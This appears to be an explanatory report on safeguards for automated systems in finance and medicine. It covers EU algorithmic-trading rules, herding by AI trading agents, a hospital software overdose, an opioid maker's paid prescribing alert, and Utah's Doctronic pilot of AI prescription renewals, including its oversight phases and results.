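Robinhood offers its in-app agents only to American customers, but the European Union's rules are an example of a stricter regime. A technical standard, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. EU law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. A language model that trades without human approval fits this definition.

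A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it works in stressed markets. A senior manager must authorise its use. The firm then introduces it cautiously, with limits on the number of securities, the size of orders and positions, and the number of trading venues.

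While the algorithm runs, RTS 6 requires the firm to apply pre-trade limits and monitor its orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders at every venue, a capability that the disable button in Robinhood's test version lacked.

Each year the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and compliance. Its risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has an audit department, and senior managers approve it. The firm must correct any weaknesses it finds. It must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

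The American market access rule focuses on controlling orders as they pass from the broker to the market, while RTS 6 also covers the algorithm that produces them. RTS 6 should therefore catch more faults before they cost money. For example, a test in a simulated market could reveal the agent that buys and sells every minute, because its losses would show up within a day of simulated trading.

However, RTS 6 would be awkward to apply to customers' agents. It binds investment firms, so a European broker that supplied an agent might well have to comply, while a private customer who connected her own would not. It is also unclear what the firm should test, because each customer's instructions to the same model create a different strategy, and changing a few words can alter what the agent does. If the developer updates the model, earlier tests become weaker evidence. A broker could test each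 model on a large sample of realistic instructions and repeat the tests after every update. This would provide useful evidence about common requests, but not about every strategy a customer might invent.

RTS 6 does not require firms to check whether a strategy suits the customer, but separate European rules do when a firm gives advice or manages a portfolio. For complex products such as options, the firm must at least ask about the customer's knowledge and warn her if the product seems inappropriate, but she can usually go ahead anyway.

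### Thousands of customers with one model

None of these rules deals well with many customers whose agents make the same trade. Suppose 15,000 agents running on the same model read an alarming story about a small company, and each sells $2,000 of the company's shares. Their orders total $30 million, perhaps more than the shares usually trade in a day. Each order passes the broker's checks because it is small and the customer can afford it. Price bands and trading pauses would slow the fall, but they would not reveal that one model had caused it. RTS 6 requires a firm to test whether its own algorithm could disturb the market, but that test does not include customers at other firms, and the same model may be trading at a dozen of them.

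In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, named this kind of herding by AI systems, and reliance on a few suppliers, among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for using AI in finance. The FSB cannot fine firms or compensate customers, so its practices have force only where national regulators adopt them or ask firms about them.

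Robinhood is unusually well placed to notice herding among its customers' agents. It receives all their orders, and for agents in the app it knows which model each one runs on. It could measure how often agents on the same model trade the same share in the same direction and report the results to regulators, though no rule specifically requires it to.

Acting on the information would be harder. In January 2021 Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares after a clearing house demanded more collateral. It then faced lawsuits and a congressional hearing. If Robinhood stopped agents from selling while prices fell, their customers would be at least as angry. Robinhood could instead spread the agents' orders over an hour, but any customer whose order waited while the price dropped could complain that Robinhood had breached its duty to seek the best price for her.

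## A hospital overdose and a paid-for alert: how computerised prescribing errors spread

Prescribing software can fail in the same two ways as trading software. A wrong order can get past the checks meant to stop it, as part of Citigroup's mistaken basket did, or one rule can take effect in thousands of places at once, as a model shared by many brokers' customers might. A well-documented case of each occurred in American medicine in the 2010s. Neither involved an AI agent, and a doctor signed every prescription in both cases.

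### How one tablet became 38½

In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic, and was due one tablet that evening. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, later interviewed the people involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) retells the main steps.

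The hospital's records software accepted a child's dose either as a total in milligrams or as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A junior doctor first ordered the Septra by weight. A pharmacist asked her to change the order so that Pablo would get 160 mg, the amount in one tablet, and she typed 160. But the software kept the unit from the previous order, so it recorded 160 mg per kilogram. Pablo weighed about 38.5 kg, and the order became:

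160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The software warned the doctor, but she saw the number she had meant to type and confirmed the order. Clinicians at the hospital often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the software did not distinguish dangerous errors from trivial ones, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), which reports a talk by Wachter.

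The pharmacist, the one person whose job was to question the dose, also passed over an alert. He was looking for the figure he had asked for, 160, and the order showed 160.

A robot then filled the order exactly and sealed the tablets in bar-coded packets. A person counting out 38 antibiotic tablets and cutting another in half would have had time to question the order.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had joined UCSF about ten months earlier, straight from nursing school, according to *The Nurse*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*. She was working on an unfamiliar ward that night. The number of tablets struck her as odd, but when she scanned the packets, the computer confirmed the dose. The scan checks each packet against the order, so it can detect a wrong drug but not a wrong order. The World (2016) reports that Levitt told Wachter she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills".

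Pablo had a reason not to object either, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed all the pills he was given. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) says that staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

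The hospital appeared to have five checks on this dose, but only the doctor and the pharmacist could judge whether it suited the patient. The robot and the barcode scan checked whether the hospital was following the order correctly, which it was. Checks that rely on the same entry tend to fail together, so another scan would not have helped.

Wachter proposed a culture in which any staff member can halt the process without fear of looking foolish. That might have helped Levitt, who had doubts. A hard upper limit on the dose would have been more dependable, because it would not have required a new nurse on an unfamiliar ward to overrule a doctor, a pharmacist and a computer.

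### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many unimportant ones. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of drug interaction warnings. It attributes this to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts, and describes how repeated false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones.

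Those figures are the top of the range, and the rate depends heavily on how the software presents the alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* counted how many flagged prescriptions a specialist hospital's system stopped at each level of alert:

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
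| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and stopped almost no prescriptions. The study suggests treating wrong doses as warnings, which is reasonable for small errors but would be far too weak for a 39-fold overdose, because 46% of the prescriptions that triggered warnings still went ahead.

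A narrowly targeted alert does better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken such a drug, but only 4% of the rest. Patients who have taken a drug before look safe and often are, but that description fits every patient whose prescription is being renewed.

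A high override rate may reflect irrelevant alerts rather than careless clinicians. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient. If only five alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times and may never learn of the five mistakes.

Going back to paper is not the answer either. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier reviews in which computerised ordering with built-in advice reduced prescribing errors. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcoding. He also mentioned an analysis of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thought this figure was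 probably too low, because few people would blame the software when a doctor ignores a good alert after seeing 57 others that day.

### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its records software for free. Drug companies paid it to create alerts that suggested tests or treatments while a doctor was seeing a patient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) sets out what the company admitted about one of these alerts.

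The sponsor sold extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over many hours. The U.S. Department of Justice later identified the sponsor as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. When talks began in 2013, Purdue and Practice Fusion discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and designed an alert to increase sales. Practice Fusion calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and up to $11.3 million in revenue. In a contract signed in 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not promote a particular product.

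The alert had three stages. The software first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. If a patient scored four or more at least twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the software suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. It then prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, referral to a specialist, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

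Doctors do use all the treatments on that menu for pain, but presenting them as equals was manipulative. In March 2016, before the alert went live, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with short-acting opioids if they used opioids. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left them out of the design. The alert therefore offered extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid and for patients whose pain was not severe.

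The software began showing the alert on 6 July 2016. By the end of November it had appeared to 97,000 clinicians during 21 million visits. The company removed it in spring 2019, after it had fired about 230 million times, or roughly 230,000 times a day.

Few doctors had reason to be suspicious. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that a dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing such an alert. In December 2016, however, Practice Fusion told Purdue that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have had worse pain to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the drugs worked, but it gave both companies a reason to look further. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the programme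 because it had not had a proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied papers for that review that did not explain the commercial purpose, and the alert stayed on.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and most of the rest settled civil claims. The civil claims also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored. Practice Fusion did not admit that allegation.

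### How much the alert changed prescribing

STAT's *Without Oversight, Electronic Prescribing Can Harm Patients* (2020) reports that doctors started more than 700,000 pain care plans because of the alert in 2016 and 2017, and that more than 140,000 patients received opioids after one. Many of those patients would have received opioids anyway, so the number doesn't measure how much harm the alert did.

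Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, come closer to measuring the alert's effect. They compared doctors who adopted Practice Fusion in 2011 with doctors who adopted other software under the same federal scheme. Columbia Business School puts the total at around 60,000 doctors. The two groups' prescribing did not differ significantly before 2015. While the alert was running, the Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the others. From 2019 to 2021, after the alert was removed, they made 11.6% more.

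Li and Zhou conclude that the difference lasted because the alert had changed the doctors' habits. Addicted patients coming back seems a less likely explanation, because the number of patients receiving the drugs had risen while the supply per patient had not, and the effect was about as large among doctors who had moved and were treating new patients. State limits on opioid supply and state monitoring programmes did not meaningfully reduce the effect. It was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement had attracted more attention, which suggests that telling doctors they had been manipulated did some good.

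The study is fairly strong evidence that the alert changed prescribing, given the similar trends before the alert and the results for doctors who moved. However, it cannot show which doctors saw the alert or acted on it, and doctors who chose free software may have differed from the others in ways that mattered only later.

### Why the altered rule was harder to see

At UCSF, one patient's order passed through many hands, and anyone who checked it carefully could have seen that it was absurd. The harm appeared within hours and could be traced directly to the order. Practice Fusion's alert reached millions of patients through a single rule. A reviewer who opened any one of their records would have seen nothing obviously wrong, because it would have shown a patient in pain, a recorded pain score, a treatment plan and a lawful prescription.

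The excess was so small that it was visible only in the totals. Li and Zhou found that during the years of the alert, a typical exposed doctor prescribed a long-acting opioid in 2.3 more of every 10,000 claims, against an average of about 24. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an investigator would need about 750,000 prescriptions from exposed doctors and as many from the others. The true number would be higher, because this calculation treats every prescription as independent, and each doctor has habits. Even a careful review of a few hundred cases could not find such an effect.

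Investigators also need a comparison group. Li and Zhou could measure the effect because thousands of doctors used other companies' software. If a single AI system handled most of a region's prescription renewals, there might be no such group.

The company with the best data may also have reasons to keep quiet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about Purdue. The settlement required an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert. In 2022, prosecutors alleged that the company had denied its overseer adequate access and had not replaced it after it resigned, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont (*The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*). Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000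 fine.

### What an AI prescriber would remove and keep

An AI prescriber would not get tired of alerts, and it could compare every dose with the patient's weight and previous prescriptions. But prescribing depends on data that pass between different companies' systems, so the AI could still receive a number with the wrong unit. It would therefore need a hard limit on the dose.

The main safeguard that autonomous prescribing would remove is the doctor. This loss looks much larger in the Practice Fusion case than at UCSF, where the doctor confirmed the overdose. According to STAT, 20% to 33% of the care plans started by the Practice Fusion alert involved opioids, so doctors who saw it still chose something else at least two-thirds of the time. They knew things about their patients that the alert did not take into account, and they differed from one another. An AI system with a biased rule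 might apply it in every case that met the conditions.

It would also remove some inconvenience that can protect patients. Finland introduced electronic prescribing in stages from 2010. A study by the STAT article's writers found that refills became easier to get and younger patients received more benzodiazepines, a group of addictive sedatives. These patients' health did not improve, and prescription drug abuse and suicide attempts increased. Utah's exclusion of addictive drugs avoids the worst of these harms. For a blood pressure drug, an easier refill is usually a benefit, though it may also mean that a patient goes longer without seeing a clinician.

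Utah's scheme keeps the pharmacist's check, which works best when the pharmacy's software has its own rules. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions of antimicrobial agents* tested separate alerts in one hospital's ordering and pharmacy systems, for drugs that patients should not take together. The ordering alert reduced the number of risky prescriptions, and the pharmacy alert led pharmacists to query more of the rest. If one company supplied the rules for both systems, both could miss a mistake or a sponsor's change.

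A bad rule is in one respect easier to correct in an AI system than in a doctor, because engineers can remove it from every copy in a day. The doctors in Li and Zhou's study were still prescribing more opioids up to two years after the alert had gone. Software's wide reach can also benefit patients. STAT describes two emergency departments that set the default for new opioid prescriptions at 10 tablets, after which the median prescription fell to 10.

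But even after the company removed the rule, prescriptions already issued under it would remain in patients' histories as established treatment, ready to be renewed. The company would have to find and recheck every patient the rule had affected, which is possible only if it has recorded which version of the rule produced each prescription. It could detect the problem by introducing each new rule to a random half of patients and comparing what the two halves are prescribed. An outside body would need access to the same data, since at Practice Fusion the people measuring the alert's effect wanted prescriptions to rise.

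## Utah's Doctronic pilot: renewing prescriptions by AI

Practice Fusion's alert could only suggest a treatment, and a doctor made the decision. Utah's agreement with Doctronic removes that safeguard in stages, until doctors review only a small sample of renewals. At last report, the pilot was still in the first stage, in which a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so its results reflect the doctor's checks as well as the AI's decisions.

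The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025 with "Draft" still in its heading. Its initial term was 12 months, which could be extended once by up to 12 more, and either Doctronic or the Office could end it at any time. The service opened to patients in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in mid-November, after the initial term had ended, which suggests that the Office extended the agreement.

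### From a photograph to the pharmacy

A patient opens a free account and verifies her identity through an outside company, so she can't get the same drug through several accounts. She photographs the label of her current medicine. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches hers. If it can't read the label or match the name, it shows a message that it can't help, with an email address for technical support.

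Next, the system checks Surescripts, the pharmacy data network, for the latest version of the prescription. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician. This would flag the case of a patient who photographs an old bottle after her doctor has halved the dose, but not one whose doctor has only told her to stop the drug, because that creates no new prescription.

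The system then interviews her about eight things:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
2. the condition it treats
3. how well it is working
4. new side effects
5. other drugs and supplements that might interact with it
6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the right laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Most of this information comes from the patient, who can mislead the system even by answering honestly. For example, someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and say so.

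If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers the case to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The agreement doesn't specify that number, which depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

A second language model reviews every conversation for mistakes. It might detect a skipped question or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the answers. But like the barcode scan in Pablo Garcia's case, it uses the same information as the step it is checking, so it can't supply a missing test result.

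The published agreement does not fully describe how the pilot runs. It requires Doctronic to pay all the costs of verifying identities and prescriptions, but Medical Economics reported in January that patients paid $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity verification and the retrieval of medical records. The Office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing, so the fee may be authorised.

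### The 192 drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations in nine classes:

| Class | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, prednisone, albuterol |
| Heart and circulation | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, flecainide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, vitamin D |
| Mental health and brain | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptives, estradiol |
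| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eyes | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

Many of these medicines carry little risk, and Americans can buy some of them, such as vitamins, laxatives and hay fever tablets, without a prescription. A few others do not seem to fit a scheme for long-term, non-addictive medicines. American labelling limits ketorolac tablets, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller, to five days of use because of the risk of bleeding, so a 30-day renewal would be dangerous. One headache remedy on the list contains butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming. The list gives no doses or forms, and Doctronic may have other rules that block such renewals.

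### The rules Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah kept its laws reserving prescribing for licensed people, but its Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce some of them while Doctronic complied with their agreement. The promise protects the company from action for unlicensed practice when its system authorises a renewal. It also protects clinicians who let the system prescribe under their names, provided they have no direct contact with the patient, and exempts the system from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

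A pharmacist could therefore receive a renewal in the name of a clinician who has never seen the request. A doctor who signed renewals without reading them would ordinarily risk professional discipline, but under this agreement the penalties fall on the company. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

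Doctronic must log every decision and report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. It does not have to contact every patient to check for harm, so a patient who develops an internal bleed and goes to a hospital might never appear in its reports.

### How many cases doctors must check

Under the signed agreement, doctors review every AI renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy (phase one). For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy (phase two). In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement does not set separate numbers for different types of drug.

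Press accounts differ on the first threshold. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) gave it as 250 prescriptions. *Medical Economics* reported 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the system could work alone in that class. Deseret News (2026) reported that the pilot could leave phase one only after at least 250 refills in each of the nine classes. That would be at least 2,250 reviews, nine times as many as a literal reading of the agreement requires.

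The pilot's slow progress is consistent with a count by class. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month from January through September, so it could have reached 250 patients within a few months even if many requests failed. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce mentions one agreed change, to the scope of the data Doctronic reports, and none to the number of reviews. The count by class may be an unpublished amendment or the parties' interpretation of the original agreement. In either case, it is safer for patients, because a good record of renewing vitamin D is very weak evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

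It could also take a long time. If 5% of requests were for blood thinners, Doctronic would receive about 13 a month and need more than a year and a half to reach 250.

The accounts of phase two conflict as well. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases, which sounds more like the agreement's third phase. If 2% of 1,000 renewals were unsafe, doctors reviewing every renewal could find about 20 unsafe ones, while doctors reviewing a 10% sample would see about two.

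Doctronic must measure how often the system approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and whether orders reach the pharmacy, but no version of the agreement sets a score that would allow or prevent the move to the next phase. The Office could still stop the pilot after bad results, though nobody outside it can tell in advance what it would consider bad. Even a perfect record in 250 cases would be limited evidence that the system is reliable.

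### The five-month results

In May, Utah released results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 cases:

| Result | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
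| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Doctor considered it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and approved about two-thirds of them. The 97% figure is the share of recommendations that at least one doctor approved.

That measure is biased in the system's favor because the second opinion can only raise the score. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, no second doctor reviewed it, and it counted as a success. Suppose the second doctor had checked every recommendation and also approved 91 in every 100. Six of those would be cases the first doctor had queried, so both doctors would have approved the other 85. The score would then be 97% if either doctor's approval is enough, 91% if only one doctor's view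 counts, and 85% if both must approve.

The better summary of how the AI performed is 91%, because a careful doctor asks for more information when something might be wrong. The second opinion has some justification, though, since doctors differ and an unusually cautious one may ask for a test that most colleagues would consider unnecessary.

Even that figure has limits, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged whether a renewal was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered. If the interview shows no sign of trouble, a doctor may reasonably approve a drug that a blood test would have ruled out. The Office has since begun an independent review, which *Nonalgorithmic* says relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

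The early results are less impressive than a figure from the launch. A state spokesperson said that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The figure probably comes from a study that Doctronic cites in the agreement. The study compared Doctronic's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, and found that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders are among the study's eight authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

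Of the escalations, 87 were overly cautious. The Office welcomed caution in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it, but Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Some tuning may be sensible, since unnecessary escalations waste doctors' time and delay treatment. However, a looser system might also approve some of the 193 cases that did need a doctor, and the five-month results would no longer apply to it.

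### What the October figures count

Doctronic reported to the state that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. The public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published the data on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the data also show 13 reviewed renewals in which both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

Fewer than 600 is at most 26% of all requests, far below the 72% in the five-month results, so the two percentages must be shares of different totals. The count of requests may include every one a patient started, and some patients will have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that is not on the list. If the AI recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, and those recommendations are the "fewer than 600", it decided fewer than about 830 cases. "Completed by the AI" can't mean that no doctor was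 involved, at least while the pilot was in phase one.

The 13 disputed renewals are at least 2.2% of the renewals the AI completed, which numbered fewer than 600. They are 0.6% of all requests, but most requests never became AI renewals. If they are the 3% that neither doctor approved, the doctors had reviewed between 370 and 520 renewals, which fits a total below 600. The five-month and nine-month figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check, but 2–3% is a much better estimate of the dispute rate than 0.6%.

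The 13 cases did not necessarily harm anyone, because in phase one a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Without that check, they might have gone out. At a rate of 3%, a system that approved 100,000 renewals a year by itself would issue 3,000 that two doctors would both have questioned. Many would probably do no harm. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors in the pilot's first three months as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

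Doctronic has also said that the pilot has had no adverse events. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the AI alone, because doctors were screening every renewal and nobody was systematically checking on patients afterwards. An outside security test found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

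### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. All 11 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed it. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that the board learned of the pilot only after it had started.

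The complaint about consultation is hard to dismiss. Doctronic's own plan, attached to the agreement, promised to share performance results with the state medical board, but nobody had yet told the board that the pilot existed. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme instead of the medical board. The state did have several Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists review the list of drugs before the launch.

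The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it does not answer the board's objection to what comes after it. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with its own concerns and asked it to push for strong safeguards.

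### Test results the system does not see

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues reported finding nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to Nonalgorithmic. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

Sacubitril-valsartan, a drug for heart failure, can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and a very high level can stop the heart. Even if the system had a rule to call a doctor when a patient's potassium is too high, the rule would not be triggered for a patient whose clinic measured a dangerous level last week but has not yet phoned her. The pharmacy network holds no test results, and when she is asked in the interview whether she has had her tests, she can truthfully say yes.

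The five-month results partly support both sides. *TechTarget* reports that the AI sometimes escalated a case because the patient needed new laboratory work, so it detects some missing information. But when doctors did not accept the AI's recommendation, they sometimes asked for confirmatory laboratory results.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the issue in its memorandum of 6 May, where it defended the pilot partly on the grounds that clinicians renew many prescriptions with little information. The Office considered three options. Utah could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video appointment. It could require the company only to recommend one of these and record why a patient declined, or it could change nothing. The Office chose the second option because a strict requirement would shut out some of the people the pilot might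 help most. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many of them may have no recent record to retrieve.

The Office also argues that safety rules should count the harm caused when people don't take their medicines. It cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Easier renewals could help with that part, but not with patients who forget their tablets or stop taking them because of side effects.

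A renewal service prevents harm only if it reaches people who would otherwise have gone without their medication. For a patient whose own doctor would have renewed the drug next week, the service is more convenient but removes some scrutiny. Utah's emergency refill rule, which the Office cites in the pilot's defence, also weakens the case for urgency, because pharmacists can already supply some patients who run out with 30 days of a drug, or the amount last dispensed. After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

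### Does the list leave out drugs that need blood tests?

The Office's choice depends partly on the memorandum's claim that the formulary explicitly excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The memorandum concludes from this that requiring full records would add only modest protection.

The list does not support that claim as written. The memorandum itself says kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, yet the formulary contains metformin and five statins. It also contains levothyroxine, whose dose doctors set by measuring thyroid hormones. Of the 42 heart and circulation drugs, 19 are or contain diuretics, ACE inhibitors or related blood pressure drugs, for which doctors normally check kidney function and blood salts. The agreement excludes controlled substances but has no rule against drugs that need laboratory tests.

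The list leaves out some of the most dangerous renewals by omitting warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin, which need especially close monitoring because the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is small. But for the 19 blood pressure and heart drugs, a doctor may need only one or two blood tests a year, and a patient can easily miss a test without noticing anything wrong. The Office's first reason for not requiring records is therefore much weaker than it appears.

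### Tighter rules for risky drugs

The same memorandum proposes new safeguards, some of which require laboratory results. The Office drew them up with clinical experts after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised the list in public:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain bleed, interacting drugs and surgery before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; first supply of 30 days; doctor's visit at about day 90, then two reviews a year; current laboratory results on file |
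| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at day 90 |

These changes are sensible because flecainide can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in patients with damaged hearts. Blood thinners also become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, as Alan Smith, the board's chair, told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The proposals also strengthen the board's complaint about consultation, because the expert review before the launch had left flecainide on the list and the state proposed removing it only after board members objected.

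The proposals omit ticagrelor, which is on the list and also raises the risk of bleeding. They single out chlorthalidone, although other diuretics on the list can disturb blood salts in the same way. A rule requiring current laboratory results will work only if Doctronic has a reliable way to obtain them, but the Office's preferred option lets patients decline this.

It is unclear whether Doctronic has adopted the changes. Fierce Healthcare reported 191 drugs in the summer, one fewer than in the agreement, but *The Salt Lake Tribune* had reported the same number in January, so the lower count does not show that flecainide has been removed.

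### Who answers for a harmful renewal

The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service seemed designed to make that right worth very little. Under the version the Office reviewed, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and its services created no doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have to buy more than 50 renewals in six months before the cap rose above $200.

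The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause, and removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the damages cap for AI renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic in practice exercises the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. In late August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap and a requirement for individual arbitration. If those terms remained in force, the state left patients exposed for months to a serious problem it had identified in May.

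Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers its AI, which would help a patient who won a claim. But winning could be difficult, because she would need to show what information the system had and why it approved the drug, and the state has excused Doctronic from the usual duty to give patients their records. The company's decision logs should contain this information, but the agreement only makes them available for review and doesn't specify that patients can see them.

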